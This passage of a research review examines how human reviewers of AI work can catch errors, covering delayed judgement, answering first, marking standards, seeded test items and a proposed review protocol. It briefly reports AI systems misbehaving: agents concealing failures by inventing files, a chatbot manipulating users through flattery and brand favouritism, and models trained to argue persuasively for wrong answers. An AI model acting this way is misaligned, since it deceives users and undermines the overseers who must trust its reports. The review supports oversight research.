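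Delaying a judgement helps only if the answer is out of sight. Dunlosky and Nelson found in 1992 that delay brought little benefit when people saw both words of a pair again before judging. A reviewer who takes a break and then rereads the AI's answer has therefore delayed the verdict without getting the better evidence that a delay can provide.

Spellman and Bjork objected to the standard explanation. Retrieving a word strengthens the memory of it, so a learner who recalls it when making a delayed prediction is more likely to recall it again in the test. The prediction may be accurate partly because making it changed the outcome. That would still help a student, but nothing a reviewer recalls can make the AI's answer more correct.

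Delay also helps people judge how well they have understood longer texts. In 2003, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault asked students to read several texts and write a few keywords for each, either immediately or after a delay. Students who waited had much better metacomprehension accuracy, meaning their ratings of how well they understood each text tracked their test scores more closely. They also made better choices about what to reread and did better on a later test. A student who writes keywords immediately can list phrases still in mind, but one who waits has to rely on the text's general meaning, which a comprehension test also depends on.

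Explaining a text can have a similar effect. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede found in 2008 that students who explained texts to themselves as they read were better judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding of zips and toilets lower after trying to explain how these work. In each case people had to produce something, and could notice when they got stuck.

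A reviewer could use these methods by reading an AI's argument, hiding it, doing something else for ten minutes, and then writing down the conclusion, the steps that lead to it and the evidence for each. Someone reviewing a memo about ending a contract might remember that the client can leave in March but be unable to say why. Rereading that part of the memo would show whether the reviewer missed the reason or the memo never gave one. A programmer could try to explain what each part of an AI-written program does before approving it.

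Nobody appears to have tested delayed judgement or delayed keywords on people reviewing AI work, and there is good reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over in full. Trying to recall a word is good evidence of how someone will do on a memory test because the test also requires recall. A reviewer has to judge whether the work is correct, and it is possible to recall an argument well even if it is wrong. If the memo gives the notice period as 30 days but the contract requires 90, a reviewer could reconstruct every step perfectly and still approve the mistake.

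Reconstruction might even make reviewers more confident in a persuasive wrong argument, because they rehearse it. A coherent argument is easier to remember than a muddled one, and Wen and colleagues' models became more consistent in defending wrong answers after training. Kelley and Lindsay found that people feel surer of answers that come to mind quickly because they have seen them before.

The method is most likely to expose missing steps, contradictions and conclusions that don't follow. It can't expose a false fact or an invented quotation unless the reviewer already knows better. It may also show reviewers that they don't understand the work well enough to approve it, which is useful if they act on it. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith in which people could skip general-knowledge questions and lost money for wrong answers. When people later had to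 answer every question, they were much less likely to be right on the ones they had skipped. But Fraundorf and colleagues also report that people sometimes don't ask for help when they feel unsure, perhaps because it takes time or might make them look incompetent.

### Early promise for answering first

A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the AI's has only their own reasoning to go over. Researchers classify this approach as a "cognitive forcing function", a procedure that makes people think when they make a decision instead of going with their first impression. Checklists and compulsory pauses are other examples.

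The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. Its wrong suggestions left the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, in the meal and replaced another ingredient.

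Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for it, or they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
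| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced false acceptance, from 64% to 48%. But people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, and by that standard the designs undid less than half of the harm. They also made no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Together, these figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and about 67% of the time under the forcing designs. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from people being more cautious about the AI's suggestions in general.

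The study is also weaker evidence for answering first than its reputation suggests. The table pools three designs, and only one required an answer before the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so the delay or the button could have contributed as much to the result as answering first.

They conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This is true of complete answers, which required finding the ingredient to replace and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers that were correct rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among others. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient the AI had missed (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), which is closer to what a reviewer does.

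Later attempts to make people think have been less successful. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of the chatbot's suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, it had no detectable benefit over no warning, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI when making decisions about mental health emergencies.

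### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of answer-first review as a safeguard. The researchers asked 48 people with medical training to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, but they had arranged for its accuracy to fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

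The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's verdict and decided whether to change their own. The researchers had predicted that this group would be better at overriding the AI's mistakes.

Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, the answer-first group got 52.1% right and the group that saw the AI first got 64.6%. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the false-acceptance rates were 47.9% and 35.4%.

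The trial is better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it made people worse. Scores varied a great deal within each group, and a simple comparison of the two averages gives a difference of 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27. The result that Schlicker and colleagues report as statistically significant is the change in the gap between the groups across the blocks.

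The accuracy of the answer-first group's unaided first verdicts stayed roughly stable throughout the experiment, but in the last block their final verdicts were less accurate than their first ones because they had abandoned right answers. They also grew less confident in their first verdicts as the experiment went on, even though those verdicts were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

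Given what they had been told, this was quite reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right on a share h of recordings, the AI is right on a share a, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the doctor is right is

P(doctor right | disagreement) = h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a]

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in ten recordings | Chance that the doctor is right when they disagree |
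|---|---|---|
| 96% (what participants heard) | 2.2 | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 31% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 73% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 100% |

A doctor who believed the 96% figure should have deferred to the AI in most disagreements, but by the second block this was the wrong policy. Disagreements would have risen from about two or three in ten cases to eight in ten, which should have been a warning. But only three people in each group said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, only a third of the answer-first group said they had noticed, slightly fewer than in the other group. People may be bad at counting disagreements while they work on individual cases, though software that recorded their first answers could do it easily.

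The trial has other limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although the results were much the same after the researchers allowed for experience. Participants heard isolated recordings in a quiet room, without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI's decline was also unusually fast and complete. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. The effect of the AI's wrong verdicts in that block therefore can't be separated from the effect of the confusing display.

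### Doctors who hardly changed their minds

Other professionals have made the opposite mistake. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's, and the other 11 saw the AI's findings alongside the X-ray from the start.

Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong and 94% accurate when it was right, compared with 62% and 96% for the other group. Across all findings, the groups were almost equally accurate, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. The study was too small to detect differences of this size reliably.

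The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Their reluctance to change probably made them less accurate. A finding is either present or absent, so one side must be right in every disagreement, and the overall accuracy figures imply that it was the AI roughly two-thirds of the time. These radiologists were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Once they had committed to a diagnosis, they seem to have dismissed AI findings that conflicted with it.

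Doctors were much more willing to revise their answers in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), reported in *From Tool to Teammate*. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, either consulting it from the start or giving their own assessment first. When doctors answered first, the AI then wrote a comparison of their assessment with its own, pointing out disagreements. These doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view, and fell in 12.

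Answering first still had no advantage over starting with the AI. The group that answered first scored 82% on average and the group that started with the AI scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that started with the AI did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so participants had more to gain from following it than from catching its mistakes. The reported results don't separate out cases where the AI was wrong, so they provide little evidence about false acceptance.

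Doctors in the answer-first group pasted their own assessments into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes didn't. An AI that can see the reviewer's answer may agree because it was influenced by that answer, so a reviewer who wants an independent comparison should keep their answer hidden until the AI has given its own.

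### When answering first can help

Answering first is useful only if the reviewer has some skill at the task. Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no questions will disagree with the AI half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. The reviewer also needs to be right about at least some of the questions the AI gets wrong, which is harder than being good on average. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters, for example, did much worse on those questions than overall. When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, answering first is harmful because the agreement looks like confirmation.

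How the reviewer settles disagreements with the AI matters just as much. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer working alone would be right on 10 of those 20 and on 64 of the other 80. The two would then disagree on 26 questions, with the reviewer right on 10 and the AI right on 16.

| What the reviewer does about disagreements | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | Right answers rejected, out of 80 |
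|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 10 | 16 |
| Always gives way to the AI | 20 | 0 |
| Investigates and settles each one correctly | 10 | 0 |

The veterinary radiologists were close to the top row, and many of the heart-sound participants were between the first two rows. Neither group could investigate much. The heart-sound participants could replay the recording but had nothing new to consult, and a second look at the same evidence often leaves both views equally plausible. Reviewers of AI work can often do better by running the code, reading the cited case or asking a colleague who hasn't seen either answer.

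The bottom row is an ideal, since real investigations sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study recorded their own estimates first, but were still more confident in the AI's wrong answers after researching them. Investigation is more likely to work when a check can settle the question, as running a program often can, than when the reviewer has to weigh scattered evidence. Even in the ideal case, 10 errors remain because the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. The advantage is that the reviewer investigates 26 answers instead of 100.

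Answering first doesn't necessarily take much longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about as long on each X-ray in either order. The doctors in Everett's study took about a minute longer on cases that lasted around eleven minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. But these tasks had short answers, and it isn't practical for a reviewer to write their own version of a 40-page report or a large program first.

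Writing a partial answer first might be enough. Before reading an AI-written clinical note, a doctor could list the symptoms and decisions it must include, which might expose omissions that are hard to notice in fluent text. An engineer could write down what a program should do with a few awkward inputs before looking at the code. None of these experiments tested partial answers, which would reveal only the errors the reviewer had thought to look for.

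## Marking standards, feedback and practice on known answers

A reviewer who answers the question first has only their own answer to compare with the AI's, and both may contain the same mistake. Education researchers have also tried giving people something more reliable, such as the correct answer, a list of points a good answer should contain, or examples that an expert has already marked. Exam boards and some university courses use marked examples to test their markers.

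### Scoring an answer against the correct one

In 2007, Rawson and Dunlosky asked psychology students to read short textbook passages and learn four definitions from each. The students then wrote each definition from memory and judged whether their version deserved full, partial or no credit. Half of them could see the correct definition while judging. In 2009, Lipko and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 13-year-olds and also tried splitting the correct definition into numbered ideas that pupils could check one at a time. "Proactive interference", for example, means that (1) information already in memory (2) interferes with learning (3) something new. Dunlosky and colleagues tested the numbered version on university students in 2011.

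The most revealing cases are the definitions that students got completely wrong, which deserved no credit. The table shows the average credit students gave these answers, as a percentage of full marks. The figures come from *Effects of Feedback on Self-Evaluations and Self-Regulation in Elementary School* (van Loon and Roebers, 2017), which summarises the three experiments.

| | Correct definition hidden | Correct definition shown in full | Correct definition split into ideas |
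|---|---|---|---|
| University students | 55% | 25% | 15–22% |
| 13-year-olds | 54% | 34% | 28% |

Seeing the correct definition more than halved the credit that university students gave to wrong answers, and the numbered ideas seem to have reduced it further. But even with the definition in front of them, students still gave some credit to entirely wrong answers. An average of 25% could mean full marks for a quarter of the wrong answers or, less seriously, half marks for half of them. Even with numbered ideas, both age groups still overrated their partly correct answers by about 20 points.

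Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) compared the two formats in *Improving calibration over texts by providing standards both with and without idea-units*. The 64 students who saw full definitions overestimated their marks by an average of 14 points out of 100, and the 63 who saw numbered ideas overestimated theirs by 6. Van Loon and Roebers found that both formats also helped 100 Swiss primary school children. But there was no group of children who saw neither format, so some of the improvement could have come from scoring the same answers twice.

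Students seem to make the remaining errors because they see ideas in their own answer that aren't there. A reviewer has no such attachment to an AI's answer, so may do better. But matching an answer to a standard still takes some knowledge, and the stronger students in Nederhand's experiment did it more accurately than the weaker ones. The Greek teachers left much of a wrong mark uncorrected even though they already knew which of the student's answers were right.

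### When there are many right answers

Reviewers of AI work often have to judge work that could be done well in many ways, whereas a definition has only one correct meaning. In 2016, Zamary and colleagues asked students to make up examples of new concepts, then judge the quality of their examples. The examples earned only about 40% of the available credit, and most students overrated them. Showing students the definition, either whole or broken into its component ideas, didn't make their judgments more accurate.

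Froese and Roelle (2022), in *Expert example standards but not idea unit standards help learners accurately evaluate*, repeated this with 131 students. The students read about eight concepts, such as social norms, and made up an example of each. When judging their examples, each student saw the numbered ideas, an expert's example, both or neither. The expert's example made their judgements more accurate and less overconfident, but the numbered ideas again had no benefit.

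Froese and Roelle's explanation is that a student who sees only the parts of a definition still has to imagine what a good example would look like, and someone who can't produce a good example probably can't imagine one accurately either. A student who sees an expert's example doesn't have to imagine one.

Rubrics for AI work could fail in the same way. If a rubric for an AI-written legal memo includes the item "identifies the main risk to the client", a reviewer who doesn't know the main risk can still tick the box. A specialist's memo on a similar contract would probably help more, although reviewers might then reject good memos just because they took a different approach. This is an inference from students judging their own work. Froese and Roelle also measured discrimination, but both improvements they highlight are in calibration.

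### Whether better judgement lasts and transfers

Reviewers don't usually have the correct answer, so practice with standards is most valuable if it improves their judgement after the standards are gone. *Learning to calibrate* (Nederhand, Tabbers and Rikers, 2019) tested this with 122 students. After each of six texts, all of them scored their own definitions unaided. Half then saw the correct definitions and scored themselves again before the next text. The table gives the average error in students' self-scores and the average overestimate, both in points out of 100.

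| | Error, never saw correct definitions | Error, saw correct definitions | Overestimate, never saw them | Overestimate, saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with the correct definition in view (second group only) | 28 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Scoring later texts unaided | 28 | 24 | 12 | 5 |

The benefit carried over to new texts, but it may have come mostly from students marking more cautiously. On later texts, students who had seen correct definitions overestimated by 7 points less and were 4 points more accurate. They could have achieved that by marking all their answers slightly lower, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. With the correct definition in view, the error fell by 9 points, more than lowering every mark by 7 points could achieve. That suggests seeing the definition helped students tell good answers from bad ones, though the margin is small.

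Seeing correct definitions also made some students too cautious. Students predicted their scores before each test, and those with middling results had been almost exactly right on average. After seeing correct definitions, students with middling results underestimated their scores by 16 points. A reviewer who was already well calibrated might similarly become too doubtful.

Nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. In the 2018 experiment, students who saw numbered ideas got steadily better at scoring new texts, but the session took only about an hour. Nederhand and colleagues didn't test anyone a week later, and they warn against applying the results to other kinds of task, such as problem solving.

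Classroom studies cover longer periods. ASCB's *Encouraging Students to Monitor and Control their Learning*, a guide for university teachers, describes a 2020 study by Händel, Harder and Dresel. Students on a psychology course could take an extra class with three mock exams. In one version, they found out which answers they had got right. In the other, they also learned about overconfidence, judged each answer, and found out how accurate their judgements were. On the final exam, students in the second version showed little or no overconfidence, while those in the first were as overconfident as students who had taken no extra class. Exam results improved by about the same amount in all three groups.

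This suggests that reviewers need to learn how often they are wrong when they feel sure, as well as which verdicts were right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because timetables determined which version students took, and those without the extra class had chosen not to sign up. The students had also practised on the same course the final exam covered. Another study in the guide, by Cogliano and colleagues, found that students judged their exam answers more accurately on questions they had practised than on others, so the benefit may not extend far beyond the practised material. Practice without feedback on judgement seems to do little. Foster and colleagues found that students who predicted their marks on 13 consecutive exams were still overconfident at the end.

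Most of these gains are in calibration. Händel and colleagues found an improvement on one measure related to discrimination, but calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions. When Van Overschelde and Nelson asked 62 students to judge how well they had learned Swahili words, delaying the judgments improved discrimination but worsened calibration.

*Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies and found only a small overall benefit. Problem solving is arguably closer to review than memorising definitions is, so this is a reason to expect modest results from training reviewers. *To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) looked specifically at discrimination, but it covered methods such as delayed keywords,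 self-explanation and rereading, which give people no correct answer to compare with. There is therefore much better evidence that standards and feedback make people less overconfident than that they help people know which of their verdicts to doubt.

Ordinary work rarely provides this kind of feedback. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that doctors may never learn of a misdiagnosis, because the patient recovers anyway, goes elsewhere or dies. Reviewers who approve a flawed report may not find out either. An organisation that wants them to learn from their mistakes has to give them some work for which it already knows the correct verdict.

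### Students who practise before marking their classmates

Calibrated Peer Review, a web-based system from the University of California, Los Angeles, builds such practice into coursework. Students write and submit a short essay, then read three sample essays of different quality that the instructor has already marked. They answer a set of questions about each sample and rate it overall out of 10. The program shows them where their answers differ from the instructor's and gives them a competency score from 1 to 6. Students whose answers differ too much have to try again.

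Each student then marks three classmates' essays, without knowing who wrote them, and finally marks their own. The classmates' ratings are combined as

essay mark = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

where m is each rating and w is a weight that depends on the marker's competency score. Suppose two weak markers with scores of 2 rate an essay 9 and 8, and a strong marker with a score of 6 rates it 4. A simple average would be 7. If the weights were equal to the competency scores, the mark would be 5.8.

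There is good evidence that students can mark each other's work fairly well. In 2000, Falchikov and Goldfinch combined 48 studies of peer marking and found an average correlation of 0.69 between students' and teachers' marks. But these studies covered peer marking in general, so they don't show how much the practice essays or the weights add. A correlation can also be high when every student marks too generously, because it reflects whether they rank the essays in roughly the right order.

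A developer could weight paid raters' votes in much the same way, by how well they judge pairs of AI outputs with a known better answer. This should reduce the influence of careless raters. It would reduce the influence of raters swayed by an assertive tone only if the test pairs included confidently worded wrong answers. Students also know that the sample essays are a test, and may take more care over them than over their classmates' work. With only three samples, a student's score also depends a lot on luck.

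### Hidden scripts in examination marking

Exam boards in England check examiners without telling them which answers are tests. Senior examiners first agree on a "definitive" mark for a selection of real candidates' answers. Ordinary examiners practise on some of these, with the marks explained, and must then mark others accurately before the board lets them start.

Most marking takes place on screen, so the software can mix more of these pre-marked answers, called seeds, into an examiner's normal work. Each question has a tolerance, the largest acceptable difference from the definitive mark. A one-mark question might have no tolerance, while a long essay might allow several marks. If an examiner goes outside the tolerance too often, the board stops them marking that question, and a senior examiner discusses the problem with them. An examiner who doesn't improve loses the work, and others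 re-mark the affected answers.

Seeds measure how people mark during ordinary work, which a qualifying test can't do. This could matter for AI review because Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A short test at the start would have made them look better than they were.

In 2018 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, estimated how often candidates receive the grade that senior examiners would have given them. It used examiners' marks on seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked. The estimates ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature. In every subject, candidates had at least a 95% chance of receiving the senior examiners' grade or one next to it.

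Careful examiners could still produce the low figure for English, because competent people can reasonably disagree about an essay. Monitoring can remove examiners whose marks are far out of line, but it can't give every essay a single correct mark. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects a seeded AI-written report that the specialists accepted may be mistaken or may hold a defensible minority view. Seeds are much more informative when the verdict depends on something people can check, such as whether a program works or a cited case exists.

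### Known good and known bad cases

Lavinda (2026), a chemist, proposes a related method for scientific work in *Known Good, Known Bad*. The evaluator sees a case that an expert has verified and a copy with one fact changed. Lavinda calls this "calibration", in the sense of checking a balance against a known weight, and the method doesn't involve stated confidence.

The paper tests the method on the free version of ChatGPT, not on human reviewers. Posing as a student, Lavinda gave it results for making adipic acid from cyclohexene and hydrogen peroxide, and asked it to calculate the yield and evaluate the work. In the next message, Lavinda told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and in the last, asked it to check the data line by line. Lavinda repeated this in a new conversation for each of five altered versions.

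| What was different | Routine evaluation | After the teaching assistant's doubt | Line-by-line check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (verified version) | Accepted | Unclear verdict | Accepted |
| Product weighed too much for the ingredients | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Melting point about 18 °C too low | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Part of the infrared spectrum misidentified | Detected | Detected | Detected |
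| Far too little hydrogen peroxide | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The error with litres is the most instructive. ChatGPT at first accepted the huge volume, concluded that the reaction must have run out of peroxide, and so calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It also praised the product's purity. After the second message it noticed the wrong unit but still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the correct figure for 2.75 millilitres is about 55.5%. Lavinda therefore recommends scoring separately whether an evaluator finds an error and whether it corrects the error properly. Separate scores would also be sensible for people who edit AI work as well as approve it.

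The verified version is just as important, because without it the extra prompting would have looked entirely beneficial. When ChatGPT was told that the teaching assistant had doubts, it kept its correct calculation but began to suggest other possible problems. In the line-by-line check, it accepted the data but called the melting point "almost too good", although nothing about it was suspicious.

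Lavinda recommends that human overseers work out the answer independently, keep a verified version, change one thing, and compare routine evaluation with an explicit check. They should then recalculate the numbers themselves and identify where the reasoning went wrong. This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes people better reviewers. The results are also weak evidence about ChatGPT in general, because Lavinda ran each case once and judged the responses alone, knowing which version each came from. Three of the five altered versions changed more than one detail, contrary to the paper's own rule. The second message combined a request to check again with an appeal to authority, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

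Matched pairs, in which the same memo appears with and without a flaw, could still help testers tell whether reviewers are responding to the flaw or are just suspicious. Suppose 60% of reviewers reject the flawed version. If only 10% reject the sound version, most of those who rejected the flawed one were evidently responding to the flaw. If 55% reject the sound version, reviewers are mostly just suspicious. Each reviewer should see only one version, because anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

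### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

All these methods need known answers, but organisations most need reviewers for work that nobody has checked. To use the methods on such work, an organisation only needs to establish the answers for a sample of it. It could pay specialists to spend a day on each of a few real outputs that an ordinary reviewer would judge in ten minutes, then put those outputs into the reviewer's normal work.

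The sample will still tend to leave out the hardest cases, since specialists can't supply a correct verdict when they disagree. An organisation can also get answers by waiting to see how the work turns out, such as whether a bug appears in the program or a court rejects the citation. But this finds only the errors that are eventually discovered, and treating everything else as correct would teach reviewers to repeat their most serious oversights.

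A more difficult objection is that planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Changing one number in a sound report usually makes it contradict the rest of the report, so a careful reader can catch the error without knowing the subject. But an AI that makes an early mistake may keep the rest of its work consistent with it, as ChatGPT did with the litres. Wen and colleagues' trained models likewise gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

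A method from software testing shows how misleading this could be. In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. If testers find s of the S planted errors, along with n real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = n × S / s

Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors in a batch of AI reports, and its reviewers find 40 of them, along with 8 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 80% of both, so there were about 10 real errors and they missed two. This estimate is too low if real errors are harder to find. If the reviewers caught only 40% of them, there were 20, and they missed 12.

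Planting many errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half of the outputs are wrong could therefore greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch in a system that is usually right.

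A bad result on planted errors is more informative than a good one. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and they probably would have done no better with subtle ones. If they had caught nearly all of the obvious ones, it would have shown only that they could recognise obvious danger.

The best test items are probably real mistakes made by the same AI system that the reviewers check, as long as specialists have confirmed them. Exam boards do something similar when they use real candidates' answers as seeds. Where real mistakes are too rare, an organisation could plant an error in the material it gives the AI and let the AI write the report. ChatGPT's first evaluation of the 2.75 litres would make a good test item because the AI produced the misleading calculation itself and a chemist already knows what is wrong with it.

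## What the evidence implies for a review protocol

None of the experiments above tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI work. Most changed one thing at a time, often on short, made-up tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight in general is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so there is little evidence about how people oversee AI systems at work. A protocol based on this research is only a starting point, which an organisation should test on its own reviewers.

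| Step | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|
| Let software check whatever a test or formal proof can settle | Mostly reasoning |
| Give people the rest, but no more than they have time for | Reasoning, and a study of patent examiners |
| Show reviewers the evidence before the AI's verdict | Reviewers of AI work, in one experiment |
| Record an independent judgement, if the reviewer has the skill | Reviewers of AI work, with mixed results |
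| Compare the work with explicit standards | Students |
| Record the reviewer's confidence | Reasoning, since confidence has often been a weak guide in AI studies |
| Measure reviewers on seeded items | Exam marking, and a test of people approving an AI agent's commands |

Suppose an AI system writes a report advising a hospital to switch infusion pump suppliers. The report adds up costs from a spreadsheet, quotes the current contract, states how often the pumps have failed, and recommends a date for the switch.

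### Deciding what people need to check

A program can recalculate the costs and search the contract for each quotation, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects its results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. They also suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the log of what it did, because agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by making up files.

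Automated checks have limits, though. A search can confirm that a quotation is in the contract, but not that it supports the recommendation. Tests of a program cover only the cases someone thought of, and in Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. A formal proof is stronger, because it can show that a program meets its written specification for every possible input. But a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what the hospital needs.

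Another AI model could check some of the claims that ordinary software can't. Naito objects that someone then has to verify the checker, and that a person who relies on an unverified checker is approving work nobody has reviewed. An organisation can partly answer this by measuring the checker on seeded items, as it does with human reviewers.

Everything else goes to people, who can review it properly only if they have enough time. Naito writes this condition as

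V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time reviewers have. A team of five with 150 hours a week between them can give 600 reports 15 minutes each. If 900 reports arrive, the team must either leave 300 unread or cut the time to 10 minutes. It is usually better to leave 300 and mark them as unreviewed, so that nobody mistakes them for checked work.

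Naito suggests plotting reviewers' workload against their errors and keeping the workload below the point where errors begin to rise. The finding that patent examiners became more lenient when they had less time supports this advice, though they weren't reviewing AI work. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative.

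A review protocol could also require fewer approvals from people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose rules that let an agent take routine actions alone and ask for approval only when a decision needs a person. An agent that needs to rename 40 files could show all the changes together instead of asking 40 times. This seems sensible, but reviewers might pay no more attention to a long list of changes than to a long series of prompts, so it needs testing too.

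### Judging before reading the AI's verdict

The reviewer should first see the question and the evidence without the AI's conclusion. For the hospital's report, that evidence would be the contract and the records of pump failures. The support for this step is fairly weak, because evidence without a verdict helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment at first, but the benefit disappeared in a later round. An AI that selects the evidence may also leave out a clause that contradicts its recommendation, so the reviewer also needs the whole contract.

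A reviewer who knows the subject then writes down a judgement before reading the report, even one as short as "the notice period is 90 days, so March is too early". Answering first reduced false acceptance in some experiments, but it didn't help the doctors using the failing heart-sound classifier, some of whom abandoned correct answers. The organisation therefore needs a rule for when the reviewer's judgement and the report disagree. Neither should win automatically, and the reviewer should go back to the contract or ask a colleague who has seen neither answer.

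Mitchell and colleagues point out that writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's also leaves a record for later analysis. An organisation could use a representative sample of work with known answers to count how often reviewers abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing the AI's, and how often they corrected a wrong one. If they abandon correct judgements more often than they correct wrong ones, seeing the AI's judgement is making them less accurate.

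Reviewers without the relevant skill should skip this step, because their guesses create disagreements without adding information. If the work needs judgement and nobody on the team has the skill, the organisation should find someone who does.

The reviewer then compares the report with a written standard, which might require the switch to comply with the notice period and the costs to include staff training. Students judged open-ended work better with an expert's example than with a list of criteria, so the best standard for the overall recommendation may be a specialist's report on a similar purchase. Writing the standard before anyone reads the AI's report also makes sense, because people who have read the report may overlook the same things the AI did.

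### When confidence should decide what gets a second check

Finally, the reviewer gives a verdict and estimates, as a percentage, how likely it is to be correct. Sending the least confident verdicts to a specialist helps only if reviewers tend to be more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the specialist would do just as well with verdicts chosen at random. Random choice would be better if reviewers are more confident when they are wrong, as Koriat's students were on misleading questions.

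Before an organisation relies on reviewers' confidence, it can use seeded items to check whether they are more confident in correct acceptances than in wrong ones. It should make this comparison because the specialist has to tell the two apart. A reviewer's overall AUC could look good merely because they feel less sure about the outputs they reject. The specialist should also recheck a random sample of confident acceptances, since otherwise the organisation may never discover errors in outputs that everyone feels sure are correct.

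### How many seeded items are enough

Mitchell and colleagues and Naito both recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but neither gives a number. With too few, the result depends mostly on luck. The approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the false-acceptance rate and n is the number of seeded errors. If a reviewer accepts 35 of 50 seeded errors, p is 0.70 and the margin is 13 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. With 200 seeded errors, the margin falls to 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

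Collecting that many takes a while if seeded errors are rare enough to pass as ordinary work. Suppose the team of five reviews 600 reports a week and 2% of them contain seeded errors. The team then sees 12 seeded reports a week, or two or three per reviewer.

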